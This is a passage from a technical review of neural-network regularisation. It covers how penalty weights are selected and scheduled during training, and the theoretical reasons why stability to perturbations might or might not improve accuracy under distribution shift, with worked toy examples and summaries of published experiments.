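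Hanselle and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 images, using 19 corruptions from four groups, all at medium severity. They selected the methods and strengths in three ways, using clean validation images, images from the three groups of corruptions not being tested, or separate images from the tested group. The third way is an ideal case because it needs labelled data from the test condition. The table shows the error in per cent, averaged over three repetitions of the search.

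| Tested corruptions | Selected on clean images | Selected on other corruptions | Selected on the tested group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| Blur | 23.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Weather | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Digital | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

Selecting the penalty weight on other corruptions removed most of the excess error for noise and nearly all of it for blur. The benefit was smaller for weather and digital corruptions, and in one of the three repetitions, selecting the weight on clean validation data did slightly better on both.

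Validation on clean images can also select the wrong method. The average error was 25.1% without any of the methods and 19.5% with worst-case perturbations alone, even when their strength was chosen on clean images. When clean validation was also used to choose among the individual methods, the error was 24.4%. Including combinations in the search lowered it only to 24.0%, because the validation score did not reflect the shift.

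The shifted validation data can be milder than the test condition. Selecting on all the corruptions at their mildest level gave an error of 27.5% at the most severe level, compared with 41.8% when selecting on clean data and 25.4% when selecting at the most severe level.

These results may understate the effect of clean validation, because the team also used it to choose the range of strengths to search. Strong settings of every method did more harm than good on the clean validation images, so the team searched only the weak end of the ranges it first tried. The search therefore excluded stronger settings that might have helped on corrupted images.

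## When in training to apply the penalty

A schedule varies the penalty weight λ during training. It can raise λ gradually, switch the penalty on late, or switch it off early. The schedule affects the final network only if training can end at more than one solution or stops before reaching one.

### When timing cannot matter

The one-parameter objective $(w-2)^2 + \lambda w^2$ is strictly convex, so it has one minimum for each λ. If training starts with λ = 1, $w$ settles at 1. If λ then drops to 0, $w$ moves to 2, as if there had never been a penalty. Only the final λ matters if training converges, but if training stops early, some of the earlier penalty's effect remains. With a step size of 0.05, ten steps after the switch multiply the distance between $w$ and 2 by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, which leaves $w$ at about 1.65.

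Timing can matter when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Suppose the loss for the two-feature toy model is $(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$, so any two weights that add up to 3 minimize it. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1.5, 1.5). With a penalty on $w_2^2$, it ends at (3, 0), which gives the brittle cue no weight. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so the weights stay put when the penalty is removed, and an early penalty can have a lasting effect. A late penalty also moves the weights from (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 0) if it has enough steps. It fails only if something stops the weights from moving, such as a very small step size or a barrier in the loss.

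### Ramp-up

In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) trained image classifiers with few labelled and many unlabelled images. Their Π-model runs each image through the network twice, with different augmentation and different units switched off by dropout. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two lists of class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with the usual augmentation, adding the penalty lowered test error from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labelled images, and from 6.05% to 5.56% with all 50,000 labels.

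Laine and Aila started the penalty weight at zero and raised it along a Gaussian curve over the first 80 epochs (passes through the training data). They stress that a slow rise was very important. If the weight rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.

A Gaussian ramp of length $T$ usually has the form

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\max}\,e^{-5(1-t/T)^2}, \qquad 0 \le t \le T,$$

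after which λ stays at $\lambda_{\max}$. The formula starts at 0.7% of the maximum rather than exactly zero. Other researchers have used different curves. *SoftMatch* (2023) gives a linear ramp, $\lambda_{\max}\,t/T$, as the form in earlier work. *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training* (2020) describes an exponential one, $\lambda_{\max}\,e^{5(t/T-1)}$, that lasts, for example, for the first 10% of training. The table gives the weight as a share of its maximum.

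| Progress through the ramp | Linear | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Average over the ramp | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Two ramps of the same length can therefore apply very different amounts of penalty.

#### Why an untrained network gives poor targets

At the start of training on ten classes, about nine in ten predictions are wrong, so a penalty that uses them as targets mostly reinforces errors. *SoftMatch* gives this as the reason for ramping up the penalty, so that the network learns from the labelled data first. The problem should be smaller when every image has a label, because the classification loss then corrects the wrong predictions.

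Even with correct labels, a strong early penalty can trap the network near its untrained state. Consider a model with one weight $w$ and the score $wx$, an anchor at $x = 1$ in the positive class, and a perturbed copy at $x = 0.5$. As in the Π-model, the penalty is the squared difference between the two probabilities. At $w = 0$, both probabilities are 0.5 and the penalty is zero. As $w$ grows, the difference rises to a peak of 0.15 when $w$ is about 2, then shrinks as both probabilities approach 1. Training must therefore pass through a region of higher penalty to get from the untrained model to a good one.

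With λ = 20 from the start, gradient descent with small steps stops at $w = 0.71$, where the objective is 0.54 and the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.67. If the same penalty starts only once $w$ has reached 3, $w$ is already past the hump in the objective. The penalty then pushes $w$ higher, and the objective falls to 0.04 by $w = 6$. Ramping λ up gradually also works if λ is still below about 15 when $w$ passes the hump.

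The trap depends on the distance measure. A penalty on the squared difference of logits would be $w^2/4$, which has no hump. The objective would be strictly convex, so the schedule would make no difference after convergence. A deep network's objective is not convex under either penalty, but the example suggests that ramp-up matters more for penalties on probabilities than for penalties on logits.

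Better targets also reduce the problem. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that the Π-model's target can change rapidly during training. In temporal ensembling, Laine and Aila replace it with a running average of the network's outputs from earlier epochs. If each new average keeps 60% of the old one, and the errors in different epochs are independent, the average has a quarter of the variance of a single prediction. Mean Teacher instead averages the network's parameters and takes the target from the averaged network. Averaging reduces noise but not the systematic errors of an untrained network, so ramp-up is still necessary. Temporal ensembling cut the error on CIFAR-10 only slightly further, to 12.16%, but it trained about twice as fast because each image went through the network only once per epoch.

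### Critical periods

Ramp-up makes the penalty weakest in the early epochs. Experiments on other kinds of regularisation suggest that those epochs can be the most important. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained two types of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. They varied the timing of either weight decay or augmentation by random crops and flips, and kept the other on throughout. The method being varied was either on from the start until a given epoch, started late and left on, or active only during a 50-epoch window.

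Stopping regularisation after about epoch 100 did not measurably reduce accuracy, and stopping earlier sometimes improved it slightly. Starting late did more harm. On CIFAR-10, test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout and 7% when it began at epoch 50, although both networks had the same objective for the last 150 epochs. In a strictly convex problem, training to convergence would have given both the same solution. The weights also kept moving after each switch, so the networks were not stuck. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that there is a critical period in which regularisation steers the network towards a region of good solutions, and that it matters little which of those solutions training then reaches.

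Their window experiment measured the gain in test accuracy from using weight decay rather than none. The last column of the table follows from their learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), which began at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch.

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 | 78% |
| 25 to 75 | 1.39 | 37% |
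| 50 to 100 | 0.24 | 17% |

The learning rate was also highest in the early window, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of a high learning rate. This matters for weight decay because it shrinks the weights at each step in proportion to the learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues found similar results with a learning rate that fell tenfold every 60 epochs, but only a quarter of that schedule's summed learning rate comes after epoch 50. They also tried a constant learning rate of 0.001, which is low, but test error was almost twice as high and the result was inconclusive.

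By contrast, a 50-epoch window of augmentation helped about equally at any point in training, even though the learning rate was shrinking. In networks without batch normalisation, augmentation helped most in the middle epochs. Because augmentation acts partly as a stability penalty, this result is the more relevant one here, and it gives little support for an early critical period.

#### Stopping augmentation early

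A more recent paper, *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025), measured in finer detail when augmentation can stop. The researchers trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch, which raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point compared with one copy. They then trained the network 200 times, switching from three copies to one at a different epoch each time. Switching at epoch 24 gave nearly the same final accuracy as keeping three copies throughout, and reduced the number of images processed by 59%. Only switches from epoch 60 onwards did better, by a margin the researchers considered too small to justify the extra computation.

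The learning rate stayed constant until epoch 100, so its decline cannot explain why so few epochs of extra copies were enough. The remaining copy was still randomly altered after the extra copies were removed, so the experiment shows when extra copies stop being useful but does not test training without augmentation. Because no network received the extra copies only late in training, the results show that early use is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

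Fukase and colleagues also propose a rule for finding the end of the critical period during a single run. They track how far the weights have turned from their starting direction and stop using the extra copies once the turning slows below a fixed rate. With a larger network, the rule changed accuracy by between −0.32 and +1.02 points on four datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 2.36 points. The late epochs also mattered when the researchers trained on only 1% of the images per epoch after the critical period. Returning to the full augmented data for just the final epoch raised accuracy by up to 11 points on CIFAR-100.

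### Penalties during learning-rate warm-up

Many training procedures begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024) found in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* that a penalty can harm training during this phase. They penalised the length of the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is meant to lead training to flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. A derivative penalty instead uses the gradient with respect to the input.

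Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ at the weights $\theta$. The derivative of $\|g\|$ involves second derivatives, but the difference between two gradients a short distance $r$ apart approximates it:

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\| \approx \frac{1}{r}\left[\nabla L\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) - \nabla L(\theta)\right].$$

Adding λ times this to $g$ gives the update direction. Zhao and colleagues applied this update to three sizes of Vision Transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They trained the networks with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. The table gives the percentage test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over several runs with learning-rate warm-up.

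| Penalty on the weight gradient | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.82 | 12.07 | 10.83 |
| Full strength from the start | 13.92 | 12.40 | 12.36 |
| λ and $r$ rise together during warm-up | 13.80 | 11.72 | 10.22 |
| λ rises, $r$ stays fixed | 13.86 | 11.47 | 9.98 |
| No penalty until warm-up ends | 13.61 | 10.68 | 9.42 |

For the large network, applying the penalty from the start raised the error by 1.5 points, while starting it after warm-up lowered the error by 1.4 points. Raising $r$ along with λ worked less well here, perhaps because a very small $r$ makes the two gradients nearly identical and their difference imprecise.

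Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of network size, optimiser and dataset with learning-rate warm-up. Applying the full-strength penalty from the start raised the error in four of them, but only the increase for the large network on CIFAR-10 clearly exceeded the variation between runs. In all twelve, starting the penalty after warm-up gave a lower error than either applying it at full strength from the start or omitting it.

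#### Two explanations

Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to Adam's running averages. The penalty makes gradients shrink faster early in training, and their analysis shows that faster shrinking makes Adam's step sizes more variable. If the variance of the gradients falls by about 1% per step for 1,000 steps, their formula gives step sizes with 50 times the variance that constant gradients would produce. About a factor of ten of that increase comes from the steps being larger on average, so the variance relative to the squared average step rises only fivefold. The analysis assumes that successive gradients are independent, which is unrealistic in training.

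Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, dispute the older theory on which this explanation builds. In their experiments, warm-up helped mainly by letting the network tolerate a higher learning rate later. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. A similar limit applies to Adam after adjusting for its scaling. Sharpness often starts high, even when each step uses the whole training set and the gradients have no sampling noise. Raising the learning rate slowly gives training time to reach flatter regions.

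This second explanation may also be a reason to delay an input-stability penalty. The penalty adds curvature, as in the one-parameter example, where λ = 9 cut the largest stable step size from 1 to 0.1. Adding that curvature while sharpness is still high could make training unstable. But neither Golatkar and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested an input-stability penalty, and both measured accuracy on ordinary test images. Their results provide little direct evidence about how to schedule a stability penalty, and none about OOD accuracy.

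### Timing in worst-case training

Worst-case training can be started late because the search for the worst perturbation takes a lot of computation and finds little of use against an untrained network. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs*, replaced the first phase of adversarial training with ordinary training. They report up to 2.5 times faster training with comparable or better accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. If an epoch with a ten-step search takes eleven times as long as an ordinary epoch, a 2.5-fold speedup means that about two-thirds of the epochs were ordinary. Adversarial training therefore does not seem to be critical in the early epochs.

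#### Catastrophic overfitting

Other failures appear later in training. Adversarial training needs much less compute if the search takes a single large step instead of many small ones. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that this can work well but can also fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under a multi-step attack collapses to near zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high.

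This is a form of gradient masking. Suppose the score is 3 at the anchor and 3 at the far end of the permitted region but drops to −3 halfway between them. A single full-length step to the far end misses the drop, but a search with smaller steps can stop inside it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed a penalty called GradAlign to prevent this. It compares the direction of the loss gradient at the anchor with its direction at a random nearby point:

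$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L_0(x),\; \nabla_x L_0(x+\eta)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the permitted size. In the toy model with score $x_1 + 2x_2$, the loss gradient points along (1, 2) at every input with the same label, so this penalty is zero however large the weights are. GradAlign therefore discourages changes in the gradient's direction, which mislead a single-step search, and relies on adversarial training to reduce overall sensitivity. It let single-step training work with larger perturbations than before. Since the collapse can happen at any point in training, applying the penalty only early would probably leave the later epochs unprotected.

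#### Robust overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training usually avoids the sudden collapse but still overfits gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that test accuracy under attack typically peaks shortly after the first large drop in the learning rate. It then declines for the rest of training, even though accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. Using the network saved at the peak matched most of the gains that later methods, including TRADES, had claimed over standard adversarial training.

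Early stopping is also a choice of timing, and it can distort comparisons between penalties. A penalty that slows the decline in performance after the peak, without changing the peak, will look useful if researchers compare the final networks but not if they compare the best network from each run.

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses a stability penalty to counter this decline. The method makes two augmented versions of each image, attacks each version separately, and penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs. Because the attacks start from different versions of the image, the network cannot satisfy the penalty just by memorising its response to one attacked copy. The penalty reduced robust overfitting for several kinds of adversarial training and also improved accuracy under types and sizes of attack not used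 in training.

Their method applies the penalty together with adversarial training, so the results do not show when in training the penalty has its effect. Researchers could test this with little compute by saving a network just before the learning rate drops, continuing training from that point with and without the penalty, and comparing both with a network that had the penalty from the start. If robust overfitting arises only late in training, applying the penalty only after the drop should be enough.

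### A penalty that switches itself off

A monotonicity penalty with a hinge needs less scheduling, because it falls to zero wherever the model obeys the rule. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, observed this in a network that estimates the range of effects a treatment could have when hidden factors may have distorted the data. This range must widen as the user allows for more distortion. The researchers penalised any narrowing, with a constant weight of 1.

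After the start of training, violations nearly disappeared and the penalty contributed negligibly to the loss. The training targets already satisfied the rule, so the network might have learned it without the penalty. The researchers report no comparison of different schedules, and the task is regression rather than classification. Still, the example suggests that a constant weight can be enough for a hinge penalty, which becomes active again only if violations return.

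### How to test timing directly

In a comparison discussed earlier, Zheng and colleagues' input-stability penalty worked as well when applied only at the end of training as when applied throughout. This counts against the idea that a stability penalty has to act early. But the comparison had no early-only version, and the late penalty adjusted only the final layers, so the result may not hold when the whole network can change.

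None of the studies in this section compares how early, late and continuous penalties affect OOD accuracy. An experiment to compare them would train one group of networks without a penalty, one with an early penalty, one with a late penalty and one with the penalty throughout. The main hypotheses predict different results for this experiment.

| What determines the outcome | Early penalty performs like | Late penalty performs like |
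|---|---|---|
| The objective at the end of training | No penalty | Continuous penalty |
| An early critical period | Continuous penalty | No penalty |
| The total amount of penalty | In between | In between |

All four groups should train on the same labeled perturbed copies, so that only the penalty differs. The early and late phases also need equal shares of the summed learning rate. With Golatkar and colleagues' schedule, training reaches half of that sum at about epoch 23 of 200, so a split at epoch 100 would give the early phase more than 95% of the total. Repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate would show whether the result depends on the schedule.

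The researchers should tune λ separately for each group, because the best weight may be higher when the penalty is applied for a short phase than for a whole run. They should tune it on validation data with a different kind of shift from the test data, and report results for both the final network and the one that scored best in validation. The tests should include corruptions not used in training, at least one natural shift and a spurious feature, because timing may matter for some of these and not others.

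If OOD accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, each group needs about 16 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. A one-point difference would need only about four runs per group. The same design would work for a monotonicity penalty if it also measured how often the rule fails on the shifted inputs after an early penalty has ended.

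## Why stability might carry over to new distributions

A well-chosen weight and schedule can make a network stable under the training perturbations. Whether that stability improves accuracy on unfamiliar data is a separate question. The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. The perturbations leave the true label unchanged.
2. The model is right at the anchor.
3. Stability learned at the training points holds at new points.
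4. The shift resembles the perturbations, or a chain of perturbations can reach it.

Pair each shifted input $x'$ with an anchor $x$ from the training distribution, and write $y$ for the true label and $f$ for the predicted one. If the true label is the same at both points, the model is right at $x$ and its prediction does not change, then it is right at $x'$. Therefore

$$P\big(f(x')\ne y(x')\big) \le P\big(y(x)\ne y(x')\big) + P\big(f(x)\ne y(x)\big) + P\big(f(x)\ne f(x')\big).$$

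The three terms on the right measure failures of the first three premises, and the fourth premise is that some pairing makes all three terms small. Suppose a chain of ten perturbations leads from each anchor to its shifted input. If the chain changes the true label 1% of the time, the model is wrong at 5% of the anchors, and each step changes the prediction 0.5% of the time, then the error on the shifted data is at most 1% + 5% + 10 × 0.5% = 11%. The true error may be lower, because the bound still counts a failure when a perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

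### Perturbations that change the true class

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a perturbation "semantic" if it changes the true class and "nuisance" if it does not. A stability penalty should use only nuisance perturbations. They also showed that a network can ignore semantic perturbations, a failure they call excessive invariance. For an ImageNet network, they constructed images that looked like different objects but received the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The failure arose in ordinary training, without a stability penalty, and a penalty that compares outputs is zero for any pair of these images.

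Training a classifier to be stable can make it less robust, because it may ignore changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Networks trained to be stable under changes of this size still classified it as a 3. To find such changes automatically, the researchers took an MNIST image, searched the training set for the closest image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the first image towards the second. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 of 100 images. They reached the same level of agreement on 88% of the images that a researcher altered by hand within the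 same limit.

One of the networks they tested was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered images but agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label is still correct after the change.

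An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered images that they saw as a new digit, compared with 8% for a defence called Binary-ABS. These percentages come from a few dozen images, but training with larger permitted perturbations also steadily lowered agreement. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports the same pattern.

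These altered images were found by deliberate search, so we can't use them to estimate how often random noise changes a digit. Random noise probably changes a digit very rarely, which makes the first premise safer for random perturbations than for worst-case ones. If a model is accurate, the perturbation that changes its output most may well change the input's true class.

#### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

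Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model much like the toy model. If we leave out some weakly informative features, their model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true class is the sign of $x_1$, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. The other feature, $x_2$, is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in general, but it predicts the class well in the dataset. With one choice of their parameters, $x_2$ matches the class 95% of the time in the dataset and 50.5% of the time outside it.

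Suppose we train a classifier to be stable when each feature can change by up to 0.99. Such a change can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$, so the classifier has to rely on $x_2$. It then scores about 95% on test data from the same collection, even under attack, but is close to chance on data from elsewhere. MNIST has a similar feature, the number of bright pixels. It helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, even when each pixel changes by 0.4, but is presumably a poor guide to handwritten digits in general.

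A better measure of perturbation size would avoid the problem if it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by comparing each new input with one labelled example per class.

A designer can still choose perturbations mild enough to keep an image's class the same. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model label 360 images altered by their six mild perturbations, and it gave the original class every time, although no people checked the labels. But milder perturbations cover less of any distribution shift.

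### Stable errors

A penalty that makes a copy agree with its anchor passes on the anchor's errors as well as its correct predictions. For example, a language model that has learned a harmful response can learn to give it more consistently. Stability could still support the second premise indirectly if correct predictions tended to be more stable than wrong ones.

To test this, Kalita and Singh combined label stability and changes in confidence into a consistency score and measured how often it ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For convolutional networks with pretrained features, the score reached 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the network's confidence on the unperturbed image. Label stability alone reached 0.700, but it was no better than chance (0.508) among predictions with at least 90% confidence. The consistency score was also worse than confidence on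 average in every other family of models they tested. For the pretrained convolutional networks, it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as confidence.

They explain this through the margin $m$, the gap between the two highest logits. For a perturbation to change the label, the fall in the top logit plus the rise in a rival's must be at least $m$. If $\Delta z$ is the change in all the logits, this sum is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta z\|$, so the label can change only if

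$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta z\|.$$

In the toy model, the margin at (1, 1) is 3. Lowering $x_2$ by 1 moves the logits a distance of 2, which can reduce the margin by at most $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, so the label cannot change. The margin can be computed from the unperturbed output, so stability adds information only if wrong predictions move further than correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement identified errors with a score of 0.515.

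Noisy images were an exception. Networks are often overconfident on them, and blurring removes some of the noise. A consistency score based on blur alone reached 0.878 on noise corruptions, compared with 0.753 for the margin. But when the researchers combined consistency with confidence and fitted the combination on other families of corruption, the gain on noise almost disappeared.

Stable errors are especially dangerous when a distribution shift changes how common each class is. Kalita and Singh trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 after removing most of the bird and cat images.

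| Bird and cat images kept | Birds and cats recognised | Perturbations that left their predicted label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% |
| 10% | 48% | 81% |
| 2% | 9% | 82% |

On the retinal scans too, recognition fell sharply while stability hardly changed. Images of drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, made up 8% of the training set and a quarter of the test set, and one network recognised only 12% of those in the test set. Its wrong predictions on these images were as stable as its other predictions. Adjusting the logits for the change in class frequencies raised average drusen recognition across the models from 14% to 53%, without any further training for stability.

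These networks were trained without a stability penalty, so the study does not show how adding one would change their errors. The relevant anchors also have to reflect the shifted distribution, because a model that is right on most of its training inputs can still be wrong at most of the anchors that correspond to the test data.

### From training points to new points

Training computes the penalty at a finite number of points. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the resulting stability extends to new inputs from the same distribution. It uses a margin that measures how much disturbance to the network's layers a prediction can withstand under the worst permitted perturbation of the input. With high probability, the share of new inputs whose predicted label some permitted perturbation can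 change is at most the share of training inputs with a margin below $t$, plus a term that grows with the network's weights and shrinks as $1/(t\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ training inputs. This bound gives no useful guarantee for a network that is only barely stable at the training points.

The result of von Berg and colleagues that stable classifiers need many parameters gives a reason why the third premise can fail. They define a classifier's stability $S$ as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The average covers the whole data distribution, not just the training set. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error that any classifier in the chosen family can achieve on new data, and suppose it is at least $\varepsilon$. If a classifier's training error is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$, then with high probability

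$$S < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family and is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $d$ is the input dimension, $K$ is an unspecified constant, and $c$ describes how the data are spread. When $p$ is close to $n$, both limits shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Typical new inputs therefore lie close to the decision boundary of a small network that has memorised noisy labels, even if the network looks stable at the training points. Where the first limit applies, a hundredfold increase in $p$ raises it tenfold. This is only an upper limit, so a large network can still be unstable.

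The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Finite family.** The family contains finitely many classifiers. A second theorem covers infinite families, but it uses a different measure of stability and requires the scores to change smoothly.
- **Unavoidable error.** Even the best classifier in the family makes some errors, because of noisy labels or because the family is too limited.
- **Isoperimetry.** Any function of the input that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

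Isoperimetry is the hardest of these to check. If $c = 1$, a function whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance has a probability of at most $2e^{-0.005d}$ of being at least 0.1 from its average. With 3,072 dimensions, the bound is less than one in two million. If the images vary in only 30 independent ways, the bound is 1.7, which is no restriction on a probability.

In experiments by von Berg and colleagues, stability and test accuracy rose similarly with network width. But the fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The team also used attacks to estimate distances to the boundary, and an attack overstates the distance if it misses a closer failure. They state that their theory gives no bound on OOD error. Support for the third premise is therefore limited to new inputs from the training distribution. Stability can weaken under a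 shift, as it did in the earlier test of monotonicity penalties with 500 features.

### Reaching a shift in small steps

The strongest theoretical support for the fourth premise is the idea that labels can spread between neighbouring inputs. In a simple example, there are five photographs of cats, A1 to A5, taken in steadily darker conditions from daylight to night, and five of dogs, B1 to B5, taken in the same way. Two photographs are linked if small perturbations can turn both into the same image. At first, the only links are between consecutive photographs in the same series.

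A classifier trained on other daylight photographs gives each of the ten a provisional label, called a pseudo-label. It labels all of them correctly except A5, the cat at night. A second classifier learns from these pseudo-labels under a penalty strong enough to make it give linked photographs the same label. It therefore has to give all five cats the same label. Four of their five pseudo-labels are "cat", so training corrects A5. Changing the graph or the pseudo-labels gives other outcomes.

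| Situation | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Only A5 has a wrong pseudo-label | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but no link joins A4 and A5 | 1 | 1 |
| A3, A4 and A5 have wrong pseudo-labels | 3 | 5 |
| Only A5 is wrong, but a link joins A5 and B5 | 1 | 5 |

In the third case, most cat pseudo-labels are wrong, so enforcing agreement spreads the error. In the fourth, the two classes merge, and every example is predicted "dog" because six of the ten pseudo-labels are "dog". A moderate penalty is safer. If the loss adds 1 for each prediction that differs from its pseudo-label and λ for each link between different predictions, then any λ between 1 and 2 corrects A5 in the first case and leaves the number of errors unchanged in the others.

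#### The expansion theorem

Wei and colleagues replace the links with two general conditions, expansion and separation. Expansion means that, within each class, the neighbourhood of any small set of inputs has at least $\bar c$ times the probability of the set, or covers the whole class. A small group of inputs with wrong pseudo-labels then has enough correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh it. Separation means that permitted perturbations change the true class for less than a fraction $\mu$ of inputs.

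Let $\bar a$ be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class, and let $c$ now stand for the smaller of $\bar c$ and $1/\bar a$. If $\bar a$ is below one third and $\bar c$ is above 3, the best classifier under their objective satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If all the cat photographs are linked to each other, and all the dog photographs are too, then $c = 5$. With one wrong pseudo-label in ten and no links between the classes, the error is at most 5%. A single mistake among the ten photographs would be an error of 10%, so the classifier makes none. The original chains expand too slowly to meet the theorem's conditions, but training still corrects A5, so those conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

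Stronger perturbations can tighten or loosen the theorem's bound. They add links within each class, which raises $c$, but they can also link different classes, which raises $\mu$. With a pseudo-label error of 10% in every class, $c = 4$ and $\mu$ close to zero, the bound is 6.7%. Stronger perturbations that raise $c$ to 10 lower the bound only if $\mu$ stays below 2%.

Expansion is plausible for images. Wei and colleagues searched among all the images a generator could produce and found correctly classified ones close to typical misclassified ones. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. Such close neighbours therefore exist in the full distribution but are rare within a training set, so the theory depends on the network generalising across the gaps between training images.

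In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) apply the expansion assumption to a shift between subgroups of the same classes. They prove that labels can spread from the original data to the new data, and that the resulting classifier can improve on the one that supplied the pseudo-labels. A third set of unlabelled data can also connect the two distributions.

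In both theories, however, training enforces agreement on unlabelled data beyond the original labelled set. In the photograph example, it uses the night images without their true labels. Most of the penalties in this report, by contrast, use only the training inputs. A penalty computed at A1 and its slightly darker copies may reach A2, but it does not enforce agreement between A4 and A5. The network's consistency there depends on the third premise, which neither Wei and colleagues nor von Berg and colleagues guarantee under shift. Expansion is therefore a good argument for stability penalties when unlabelled data from the new distribution are available, but a much weaker one otherwise.

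### Two kinds of noise in the toy model

In the toy model, the learned weights depend heavily on which input is perturbed. Training starts from weights of 1 and 2, where the earlier simplified loss, $(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$, is already zero. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on $x_2$ adds a penalty of $\lambda\sigma^2 w_2^2$, and noise on $x_1$ adds $\lambda\sigma^2 w_1^2$. The table shows the weights after training to convergence with $\lambda\sigma^2 = 0.1$. In the shifted input (1, −1), the brittle cue has reversed, but the true class is still positive.

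| Noise on | Final weights | Logit at (1, 1) | Logit at (1, −1) | Probability of the true class at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1, 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.269 |
| $x_2$ only | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| $x_1$ only | 0, 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.047 |
| Both features | 1.43, 1.43 | 2.86 | 0 | 0.5 |

Noise on $x_2$ removes the model's reliance on the brittle cue. Noise on $x_1$ removes its reliance on the durable cue, so the prediction on the shifted input becomes confidently wrong. This can happen even if the first three premises hold. Faint noise on $x_1$ need not change the true class, the model classifies (1, 1) correctly, and it is stable to noise on $x_1$ at every input. Only the fourth premise fails, because the shift changes $x_2$. Noise on both features is better than no penalty here, but it leaves the prediction undecided.

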